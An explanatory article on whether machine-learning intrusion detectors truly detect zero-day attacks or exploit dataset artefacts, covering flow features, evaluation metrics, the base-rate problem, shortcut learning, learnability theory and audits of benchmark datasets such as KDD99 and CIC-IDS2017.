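# Machine learning for zero-day attack detection: do models learn attack patterns or dataset artefacts?

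## Zero-day attacks, learned detectors and the data they are tested on

An intrusion detector inspects network traffic and raises an alarm on suspected attacks. Researchers have used machine learning to train them since the 1990s, partly to avoid writing detection rules by hand and partly in the hope that a trained model would recognise attacks it had not been trained on. The hardest of these to detect is the zero-day attack, which exploits a vulnerability unknown to the defender or vendor when the attacker uses it. It is called "zero-day" because they have had zero days to prepare.

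Many studies report that learned detectors catch nearly every attack in their tests, including kinds absent from training. Critics suspect that much of this success comes from peculiarities of the test data. Judging the dispute requires knowing what information a detector has, how researchers score it and where its training data come from.

### Three meanings of "zero-day"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *zero day attack* defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software. Google's threat researchers use a slightly looser definition, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. They count any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a public patch existed, even if the vendor already knew about it. Few vulnerabilities meet this definition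 each year. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

Log4Shell, a zero-day flaw in a widely used Java logging library, became public in December 2021. An attacker sent text that the library would write to a log. The library treated part of the text as an instruction to look something up on a remote server, and could then load and run the attacker's code. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) points out that running code on someone else's machine is an old goal. Only the vulnerability was new, though it had been present in affected systems for more than eight years.

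Papers on detectors often use "zero-day" in a different sense. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021) treat "previously unseen" and "zero-day" as synonyms when they explain why signature rules fall short in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*. But an attack can be unseen just because its type is missing from a detector's training data. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had been public for three years when researchers staged an attack exploiting it for a 2017 dataset. Removing the Heartbleed records from that dataset before training makes the attack unseen by the detector, but doesn't make it a zero-day attack.

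An even looser usage covers altered versions of known attacks, such as a familiar exploit with a disguised payload. Jibunoh and colleagues found this usage in a study of "zero-day" flooding attacks from internet-connected devices, where the detector had in effect learned to handle variations in payload. They would not call any of these attacks zero-day, because their definition excludes new techniques aimed at a known vulnerability, however unfamiliar the traffic looks. This matters when reading results, because a detector can do well on disguised or unseen attacks without having been tested on an unknown vulnerability.

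### Signatures and learned detectors

Traditional detectors work from signatures. An analyst studies a known attack, finds something distinctive in its traffic and writes a rule that matches it. For Log4Shell, a simple rule searches incoming requests for "jndi", the name of the lookup feature that the exploit triggers. Such a rule takes little compute to run, and analysts can see why it raised an alarm. But nobody could have written it before the flaw became known, and attackers soon found ways to disguise the string.

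Encryption has weakened this approach further, because rules cannot match encrypted content. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes how privacy rules, traffic volumes and encryption pushed the field towards flows. A flow is a record that summarises one network conversation, including its duration, packet counts, sizes, timing and flags (control markers in packets that, for example, open or close a connection).

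A supervised detector learns from traffic that someone has labelled benign or attack. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible, and nobody specifies which properties of the traffic should matter. If attacks have something in common that ordinary traffic lacks, a model fitted to old attacks may flag new ones. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description for a 1999 data-mining contest, some intrusion experts believed that most novel attacks are variants of known ones. (They also thought signatures might be enough to catch the variants.)

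An anomaly detector trains only on benign traffic and flags whatever deviates from it. In theory this suits zero-day attacks better, because it requires no examples of attacks. But it works only if attacks differ from benign traffic in the features the detector measures, and if benign traffic stays much as it was during training. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, stress that networks change constantly as people connect devices and adopt new applications. The detector can flag these harmless changes as well.

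Papers also differ in what they mean by "anomaly-based". Goldschmidt and Chudá use the term only for systems that react to departures from the norm, while Sarhan and colleagues use it for systems that match attack behaviour, including supervised models.

### One attack, from packets to alarm

On 4 July 2017, between 2 and 3 pm, researchers used a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack tools, to try password after password on a web server. They had set up both machines for the purpose. The timetable in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists the attack as SSH-Patator, after the remote-login protocol SSH and the password-guessing tool Patator. For a similar attack the following year, the researchers gave Patator a list of 90 million words, according to the institute's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*.

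Every password guess generates network traffic. The attacking tool opens a connection, agrees on encryption keys with the server, and submits a username and password, which the server rejects. After a few rejections, the connection closes and the tool opens another. An observer on the network between them can record the packets' addresses, sizes and times but cannot read the encrypted passwords.

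Software then turns the packets into flow records by grouping those that share source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and a transport protocol. The port number indicates the service, such as 22 for SSH. CICFlowMeter, which was used to make both of the institute's datasets, treats the direction of the first packet as "forward", keeps separate counts for each direction and normally ends a record when the connection closes. It computes more than 80 features per flow. The values below are invented, but plausible for one guessing connection and for an administrator working on the same server.

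| Feature | Guessing connection | Administrator's session |
|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 22 | 22 |
| Duration | 9 s | 1,800 s |
| Packets, client to server | 20 | 3,000 |
| Packets, server to client | 25 | 3,000 |
| Bytes, client to server | 2,000 | 210,000 |
| Bytes, server to client | 2,700 | 600,000 |
| Mean time between packets | 0.20 s | 0.30 s |

A trained model takes one such column of numbers and returns a score, perhaps 0.93 for the guessing connection and 0.04 for the administrator. The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and the detector raises an alarm on every flow that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traffic.

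An employee who mistypes a password three times would leave a record much like that of an attacker guessing passwords. The attacker's repeated attempts reveal the attack, but no single flow contains that repetition. The 1999 contest data has features meant to capture it, such as the number of connections to the same host in the past two seconds. It also includes a count of failed logins, which its designers took from packet contents that encryption would now hide. Even so, El Mahdaouy and colleagues observe that in most of the literature, detectors still classify each flow on its own.

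### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks, and a detector produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign flows | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attack records flagged, in this case 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign records flagged, in this case 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. The detector raised 189 alarms and 90 were right, so its precision is 48%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, is 0.62. Accuracy, the share of all records classified correctly, is 98.9%, but this figure is nearly useless because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

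Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attacks make up a share π of all flows, D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The detector above, with D at 90% and F at 1%, has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half attacks. On a network where one flow in 10,000 is an attack, its precision drops below 1%, and an analyst would see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one. This is the base-rate problem, and it also affects F1, which is calculated partly from precision. The mix of attacks and normal traffic in test sets can be far from realistic. Sarhan and colleagues counted 96% attack flows in ToN-IoT, one of the standard datasets, and at that share the same mediocre detector would reach a precision above 99.9%.

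AUROC does not depend on the mix of attack and benign records. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack record scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose two attack records score 0.9 and 0.6, and three benign records score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack record scores higher in five of the six possible attack-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. However, AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, including ones no operator would choose, such as those that would flag a third of benign traffic. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be unusable at false-positive rates that are practical on a real network.

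### The datasets

A handful of public datasets supply most of the evidence on learned detectors. Goldschmidt and Chudá downloaded and compared 89 public datasets. They also found that 29% of 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023 used CIC-IDS2017, more than any other public dataset. The 1998 traffic behind KDD99 and NSL-KDD has nearly disappeared from those conferences, though many recent studies elsewhere still rely on it. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of KDD99, made after Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found a huge number of redundant records in the original. Two other datasets, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, come from UNSW, an Australian university.

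| Dataset | Year of traffic | How its makers produced the traffic | Records | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 1998 | Simulated US Air Force network | 4.9 million for training, 311,000 for testing | 24 in training and 14 more in the test data: denial of service, probing, break-ins from outside, privilege escalation |
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | Same traffic, duplicates removed | 126,000 for training, 22,500 for testing | Same four families |
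| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Commercial traffic generator in a laboratory | 2.5 million | Nine, including exploits, fuzzers, backdoors, reconnaissance and worms |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | Small testbed with 25 simulated users, over five days | 3.1 million | 14, including password guessing, denial of service, web attacks, Heartbleed, botnet and port scans |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | Testbed of 420 machines and 30 servers on Amazon's cloud | 16.2 million | 14, largely the same families as in 2017 |
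| ToN-IoT | 2019 | Testbed with physical and virtual smart devices | 22.3 million | Nine, including scanning, denial of service, password guessing and ransomware |

In all six datasets, researchers staged both the attacks and the benign traffic. For UNSW-NB15, they ran the generator twice, first for 16 hours at one attack per second and then for 15 hours at ten per second, according to *UNSW-NB15*, a catalogue entry from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. For CIC-IDS2017, they kept Monday free of attacks, then ran attacks one after another in fixed slots from Tuesday to Friday, most of them from a single Kali machine. This is normal practice. Of the 89 datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá compared, 71% contain only emulated benign traffic and 17% only real benign traffic.

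Privacy is one reason. A recording from a working network contains people's addresses and sometimes the content of their messages, so organisations either keep it to themselves or remove so much that it loses much of its value. Recordings are also hard to label. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts struggle to verify whether a flow is malicious, that detection tools contradict one another, and that an infected computer still produces legitimate traffic alongside malicious traffic. A real recording labelled benign may also contain undetected attacks.

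A testbed removes most of this trouble, because the people who launch the attacks know when and from where they launched them, and can label the records from their own notes. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity labelled its 2018 flows using the attack schedule, addresses, ports and protocol. UNSW labelled ToN-IoT using timestamps and the attacking machines' ten consecutive IP addresses.

### Attack pattern or artefact

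With that labelling method, a model could score well on ToN-IoT without learning anything about attacks. If the source address is one of its features, it could nearly reproduce the labels by memorising ten addresses. Researchers therefore often delete the address columns, but other features can carry similar information. The set of 43 features that Sarhan and colleagues proposed as a standard includes the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that starts at a number set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at every router. If all the attacks come from Linux machines outside the firewall and most of the ordinary traffic comes from Windows desktops inside it, this counter can separate the two groups whatever the attackers are doing.

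Such a regularity is a dataset artefact. It separates attack from benign records in one dataset because of how its makers built that dataset, not how attacks work. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artefact and so fails once the artefact is gone.

An attack pattern follows from what the attacker has to do. Someone guessing passwords needs many attempts, most of which fail, and each failure is a brief exchange with a login service. This stays true when the network, the attacker's machine or the tool changes. A detector that has learned this pattern should still detect the attack after all three change, and should not raise an alarm just because a harmless computer has the same time-to-live value as the attacker's.

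Some regularities fall between attack patterns and dataset artefacts. For example, the password-guessing tool Patator may make a fixed number of attempts per connection, at a characteristic rate. A model that has learned these traits would recognise Patator on a different network but might miss a new guessing tool.

Detecting unseen attacks requires still more, since the model must have learned something that the old attacks share with the new one. This is plausible for some pairs of attacks. Password guessing and port scanning, for example, both produce bursts of short connections, many of them unsuccessful. But according to the UCI KDD Archive's description, attacks that break into a machine or raise an intruder's privileges normally involve a single connection, with the malicious part inside the data it carries. A flow record of such an attack may contain nothing that a model could have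 learned from guessing or scanning. When a study reports that its detector caught 99% of such attacks without any training examples, it is unclear whether the detector relied on traces of the attack itself or of the way someone staged and labelled it.

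## Why a high test score cannot show what a detector has learned

Suppose researchers build a laboratory dataset of 500 benign flows and 500 password-guessing flows. Every attack comes from one Linux machine, whose packets reach the recording point with a time-to-live value of 62. The benign traffic comes from Windows desktops, and its packets arrive with a value of 126. The researchers also record how many logins failed on the server during each flow.

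Two simple rules separate these records well. One flags every flow with a time-to-live value below 100, and it classifies every record correctly. The other flags every flow with three or more failed logins. It catches 470 attacks, misses 30 in which the attacker made only one or two guesses, and flags 20 benign flows from people who kept mistyping their passwords. It classifies 95% of the records correctly.

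The model will learn the time-to-live rule because it agrees with the labels more often. A random split assigns individual records at random to the training and test sets, so the same rule also scores higher on the test set. If the researchers train on 800 flows and test on the other 200, the time-to-live rule scores 100% and the failed-login rule about 95%.

Now someone installs the detector on a second network, where attackers and employees all use Windows and every packet arrives with a time-to-live value near 126. On another 500 benign and 500 attack flows, the time-to-live rule detects none of the attacks, so its accuracy drops to 50%. The failed-login rule still detects about 470 of them.

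The two rules give different results on only 50 of the 1,000 lab flows, and the time-to-live rule is right in all 50 cases. A larger sample from the same lab would contain more such cases and make the wrong rule look even better. The researchers would need benign flows from a Linux machine or attacks from a Windows one to show that the rule is wrong, and their lab produced neither.

The example is invented, but auditors found a real time-to-live artefact in traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned in the late 1990s. Datasets with a single attacking machine still appear. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a recent dataset of attacks on smart devices. Across six of its seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one address.

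### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a similar example with pictures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

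At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on data from the same source can distinguish between these rules. They also describe a real model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and its predictions relied largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate.

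Training is part of the cause. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common training objective for classifiers encourages a neural network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. More data rarely helps, because it usually contains the same regularities.

The type of model also affects how much an artefact can raise the score. In the dataset that Roy and Minu studied, each attack category has its own recording period, so a flow's timestamp is a strong clue to its label. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attack and benign flows. Adding timestamps to the features raised the macro-F1 of LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, from 92.6% to 99.3%, while a linear model stayed at 90.6%. Decision trees can single out the hours of an attack, but a linear model can only raise or lower a flow's attack score steadily with time.

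Encryption leaves a model with little besides such clues: headers, timing and flow metadata, as *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) notes.

None of this proves that a high-scoring detector has learned a shortcut. If everyone in the lab had used the same kind of machine, the detector would have learned the failed-login rule and worked on the second network. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results just as well. They recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data and have a clear correct answer. They also prefer tests on which most current models do poorly. Tests chosen for their difficulty are good for finding weaknesses, but they cannot show how often detectors fail in general.

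### Why novel attacks are a harder target

Even a detector free of shortcuts may struggle with attacks absent from its training data. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, compare intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning already worked well, such as character recognition, translation and spam filtering. In those tasks, a model trains on examples of every class and learns to tell them apart, but someone building a detector for novel attacks has no examples of them to train on.

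Anomaly detectors get around this with a closed-world assumption, in which their developers specify what normal traffic looks like and treat everything else as an attack. Sommer and Paxson accept that this can work if the model is very precise or mistakes do little harm, but they doubt that network traffic allows such precision, because it consists of many individual sessions and varies enormously. In the 1989 measurements they show of a local network, traffic comes in bursts at every scale from a hundredth of a second to 100 seconds, so averaging over longer periods does not produce a stable baseline.

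Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A bad product recommendation does almost no harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do far more damage. The analyst must also work out whether the unusual traffic behind each alarm is an attack, a difficulty Sommer and Paxson call the "semantic gap". The first backup to a new server is unusual but harmless, while an intruder with a stolen password may look like any other employee. In 2010, they found hardly any learned detectors in real-world use. Operators relied on Snort, which matches traffic against signatures.

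Their argument applies most directly to anomaly detectors, because supervised detectors have examples of old attacks. But a supervised detector only divides all possible flows into a benign region and an attack region. A new kind of attack may fall in a part of that space with no training examples to determine how it should be classified.

### The base-rate problem

The precision formula given earlier follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of flows that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate, then a randomly chosen flow has probability πD of being an attack that raises an alarm and probability (1 − π)F of being a benign flow that raises one. Precision is the share of alarms that come from attacks, which is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

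Suppose 10 flows in a million belong to attacks, and the detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 8 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.08%. An analyst would have to check about 1,250 alarms to find one real attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 125,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for a small site that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught all 20 of those records would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to 2%, even if the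 detector still caught all 20. Axelsson also cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people would stop trusting an alarm system if half its alarms were false.

The lab dataset is too small to show that a detector meets this standard. A detector that raised no false alarms on 500 benign flows could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent benign flows without one false alarm. The failed-login rule captures a genuine attack pattern, but it flagged 20 of 500 benign flows, which would mean 40,000 false alarms per million benign flows, far more than the standard allows.

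This calculation treats every record as a separate decision, which is too pessimistic for noisy attacks. A port scan can leave thousands of flows, and a system that combines them can ignore isolated alarms. Axelsson acknowledges a similar exception for anomaly detectors that look for stolen accounts, where an intruder's activity may extend over many records. Combining records does not help detect an exploit that needs only one connection.

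### An upper limit on errors in a new network

Axelsson's calculation takes the detection and false-positive rates as given, but both can change when a detector moves to another network. *DI-NIDS* (2022) reports severe losses when features there have a very different distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error after such a move. The "source" is where the training data come from, and the "target" is where the model will work. For any rule in the set a model could learn,

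target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

(When researchers estimate d from a finite sample, the limit includes a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.)

The source error is what an ordinary test estimates. For the time-to-live rule in the lab, it is zero.

The divergence term, ½d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules changes from source to target, for the pair of rules where it changes most. Suppose the model can learn only the time-to-live rule and the failed-login rule. They disagree on 5% of the lab flows. On the second network, the time-to-live rule flags nothing and the failed-login rule flags 490 of 1,000 flows, so they disagree on 49%. The difference, 44 percentage points, is ½d.

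The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule achieves. The failed-login rule is wrong on 5% of flows in both the source and the target, so λ is 10%. The limit for the time-to-live rule is therefore 0 + 44 + 10 = 54%, slightly above its actual error of 50%.

The proof compares the learned rule with the rule that has the lowest combined error on source and target. On the target, the learned rule can be wrong only where this best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

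Researchers can estimate a closely related divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source records from target records. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But calculating λ requires labels from both the source and the target. If λ is large, no available rule works well on both, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that one cannot hope to find a good target rule by training on the source alone.

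An attack type unlike any in training can make the limit useless. Rules that agreed on every training record may classify the new attack in opposite ways, so the divergence may be large. Nobody can estimate the divergence or λ in advance, because nobody has a sample of the attack. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so the detector might still catch the attack, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

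Rare attacks create another difficulty because the limit applies to errors across all flows. If 10 flows in a million are attacks, a detector that misses all 10 and raises no false alarms has an error of 0.001%. Even a limit as low as 0.001% would therefore allow a detection rate of zero.

### Learning from benign traffic alone

Theorists treat anomaly detection as a form of out-of-distribution detection, in which a model trains on data from one distribution and must flag data from any other. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a model can learn to do this. They call the task learnable if there is an algorithm whose expected error approaches the best achievable as training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

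They proved that no algorithm can do this in general if familiar and novel data may overlap. For example, both attackers and forgetful employees produce flows with three failed logins. The best rule flags these flows if attacks are common and lets them through if attacks are rare, but benign training data contain no information about how common attacks will be.

Fang and colleagues found that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Flow records on a computer meet this condition, but 80 features with a thousand possible values each allow 10²⁴⁰ combinations, so finiteness is of little practical help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, contains similar impossibility results for AUROC. AUROC depends on neither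 a threshold nor the share of attacks, so uncertainty about these cannot be the only obstacle to learning detection.

These theorems require success against a very wide range of possible novelties. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for assumptions that make the task feasible. They also relaxed the definition, so that the amount of training data needed could vary from case to case. The main results look like this when applied to traffic:

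| Assumption about benign and novel flows | Learnable from benign flows alone? |
|---|---|
| They may overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap | Not in general, even under the relaxed definition |
| A gap of at least a fixed, known size separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of one or the other varies smoothly | Yes |

In the last two cases, if benign flows also stay within a region of limited size, we can tell in advance how much training data will be enough. For flows separated by a gap, the method is to flag every flow that is farther than the width of the gap from every benign flow in the training data.

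Whether real traffic has such a gap depends on the attack and the features. A heavy flood may look unlike any benign traffic, while a guessed password can look almost the same as a mistyped one. Attackers can also make their traffic look more ordinary. Where a gap does exist, it may be an artefact. In the lab dataset, time-to-live values of 62 and 126 put the attacks far from the benign flows, so an anomaly detector could catch every attack by relying on the same artefact as the supervised detector.

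### What attacks have in common

Worst-case theorems may be too pessimistic about real attacks, because attackers have to achieve something. An attacker who doesn't know which services a network runs may scan for them. Flooding a server takes a lot of traffic. Malware under remote control has to contact its controller, often at regular intervals (beaconing). Attacks that exploit a new vulnerability can still involve these behaviours. The Log4Shell exploit made servers contact a machine the attacker chose, as older attacks had done. If the features capture such a shared mechanism, a detector could reasonably generalise from old attacks to new ones.

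Roy and Minu provide some evidence on how visible these mechanisms are. They trained models on some recordings from CyberFlowIoT-GICAP and tested them on others. They used 55 features of flow behaviour, such as volumes, packet sizes and timing, and left out addresses, ports and timestamps. The detection rates below are for their three nonlinear models.

| Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Flooding and other denial of service | 99.9–100% |
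| Scanning with the tool Nmap | 99.8–100% |
| SQL injection (slipping commands to a database) | About 100% |
| Password guessing | 66–98% |
| Injecting messages into MQTT, a protocol for smart devices | 86–89% |
| ARP spoofing (diverting local traffic through the attacker's machine) | About 36% |
| Beaconing through DNS, the internet's address lookup system | 0% |

The result for beaconing shows that a detector cannot use a shared mechanism that its features do not capture. Each beacon was an ordinary-looking lookup of 60 to 80 bytes, and only 1,611 of the more than a million flows were beacons. As with password guessing, a single flow record does not show the repetition that might have revealed them. When addresses, ports and protocol details were included, the same three models found 28% of the beacons. Roy and Minu think the models had memorised the attacker's address. That is plausible,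 but their comparison removed the ports and protocol details along with the addresses.

The high figures for flooding and scanning are encouraging, but they come from a narrow test. All seven attack types were in the training data, all recordings came from one testbed, and nearly all the floods and scans came from one machine. Roy and Minu call the patterns behind these figures "invariant", but they did not test whether the patterns hold on another network or for an attack type absent from training.

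A stronger test would separate the attack mechanism from everything else the attack records share. Researchers could train a detector on several kinds of scan, then test it on a different kind, with new tools, new machines and a new network. They would set the alarm threshold beforehand using benign traffic from that network. If the detector has learned what scanning looks like, changing the attacker's operating system should make little difference, but slowing the scan to one probe an hour should make it much harder to detect. The detector should also do worse on an exploit that needs only one connection. If it caught the exploit as well as it caught the scans, researchers would first suspect a shared artefact.

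Another check would be to test the detector on harmless traffic that uses the same mechanisms as attacks. Inventory tools scan networks, backups move large volumes of data, and software updaters contact their servers at regular intervals. A detector that has learned these mechanisms may flag such programs too, so an analyst could face many false alarms even if the dataset contained no artefacts.

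## What audits found inside the benchmark datasets

For its 1999 evaluation of intrusion detectors, DARPA had MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulate five weeks of traffic on a military network. Eight organisations used the first three weeks to develop 18 detectors, then used them to search the last two weeks for 201 attacks. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) tested a detector on the same data that they said "could not possibly work". The detector reads one byte of each packet that opens a connection from outside, and raises an alarm if the byte's value did not appear in training.

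The best version, which reads the third byte of the sender's address, found 79 of the 177 attacks visible in the recording (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation found 40–55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

Mahoney and Chan traced this success to the simulated background traffic. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections during the simulation's two attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. On a real university server, they counted 24,924 such addresses, 53% of which first appeared in the second half of the recording. New visitors are normal on a public web server, but a new address in the simulation was more likely than not to belong to an attacker.

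The time-to-live artefact had a similar origin. Attack packets had values one lower than those of background packets, probably because the laboratory generated the attacks on a different physical machine. A letter published by KDnuggets (2007) gives the values as 126 or 253 for attacks and 127 or 254 for almost all benign packets. The one-byte detector found 24 attacks from time-to-live alone, with four false alarms.

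Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulation with an equal duration of traffic from the university server. One server is a small sample of real traffic, but it was enough to defeat a detector that had rivalled the best systems of 1999. The address version, which had found 79 attacks, now found none, and the time-to-live version found five, with 43 false alarms. Five other, more serious anomaly detectors also found fewer attacks in the mixed traffic, though the reasons for their remaining detections were more plausible.

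KDD99, which came from the 1998 round of the same programme, also contains many repeated records. Tavallaee and colleagues found that duplicates made up 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records. Floods and scans repeat the same action thousands of times, and many of the resulting connections look identical once reduced to a few dozen features. A detector that recognises one common flood record therefore gets credit for it thousands of times, but catching or missing a rare break-in hardly affects its score.

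### The "Why 6?" puzzle

Quirks in test data can also influence a detector's design. Stide, an anomaly detector from the University of New Mexico, monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It stores every sequence of a fixed length that occurs in normal runs, then flags any sequence it has not stored. Its developers found that they needed sequences of at least six calls to detect every intrusion in their data. Other researchers also used six, but nobody knew why it worked.

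Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, repeated the experiments on the original data. They suspected that the data contained a minimal foreign sequence, their term for a sequence that never occurs in normal runs although all its shorter parts do. For example, normal runs might contain "open, read" and "read, send", but never "open, read, send". A detector would then have to examine three calls at a time to flag the longer sequence, because both pairs in it are normal.

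In the New Mexico data, one recording of an attack on a mail program caused no alarm when the detector used sequences shorter than six system calls, because the recording's shortest minimal foreign sequence was six calls long. All the other intrusions were detectable at shorter lengths, so the recommended length would have been lower without this recording. Another team, working with different data, had already been surprised to find that a length of two worked as well as six.

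Tan and Maxion found evidence against a rival explanation, that a sequence length of six reflects something about how programs behave. Two other researchers had suggested this by showing that the next system call becomes almost fully predictable once the preceding six or so are known. Tan and Maxion calculated the same measure of unpredictability for 100,000 random symbols and got a very similar curve, which dropped to zero at length six. In a sample of that size, nearly every long sequence occurs only once, so whatever follows it looks perfectly predictable.

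### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

CIC-IDS2017 was meant to be a more realistic replacement for these old datasets. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) read the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that produced its flow records, and inspected the packets behind those records. They found errors at nearly every stage of the dataset's creation.

The largest error was in how CICFlowMeter handled the end of a connection. In TCP, the protocol that carries most of this traffic, each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has no more data to send, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the packets that followed, usually just two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. Engelen and colleagues call these leftover flows "TCP appendices", and they make up 25.9% of the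 dataset. About half of the 5,898 flows labelled as SSH password guessing disappeared when the team repaired the program.

Another problem was that the dataset's makers labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during the scheduled attack period as an attack, without checking what it contained. The botnet's controller rejected two out of three connections from an infected machine, but these empty attempts still counted as botnet traffic. Most flows labelled as web password guessing also carried no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues gave such flows a new label, "Attempted".

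The attack generated with Hulk, a denial-of-service tool, accounts for about 41% of all attack flows in the original data, but it did not work. Hulk should make a web server hold connections open for about two minutes, but the version used sent requests to close them. Relabelling cannot fix this, and the corrected dataset still contains 158,469 Hulk flows.

To see how much the errors mattered, the team trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest. They counted "Attempted" flows as benign.

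| Attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 5,898 | 2,980 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

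Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times, because the rare classes hardly affect it. (The results for cross-site scripting and SQL injection rest on a handful of test flows.)

Most scores that changed after the correction went up, so the errors had not been inflating them, but the errors had affected what the model learned. In the original data, it recognised botnet traffic by packets marked RST, which reject or abort a connection, so it had learned to spot failed connections. The score for Slowhttptest, which sends fragments of a web request at intervals, barely changed, but after the correction the model began to use the time between packets, as a human analyst would.

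The corrected botnet score also needs some caution, because the model may have replaced one shortcut with another. The absence of RST packets had become an important sign of botnet traffic, probably because the team had just relabelled the rejected connections as benign.

### Corrections to the corrections

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and found many more undocumented errors in both datasets, from how the attacks were run to how the traffic was labelled. They reverse-engineered the labelling rules, corrected them and rebuilt the flows from the packets. Rebuilding increased the 2018 dataset from about 16 million flows to about 63 million, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026).

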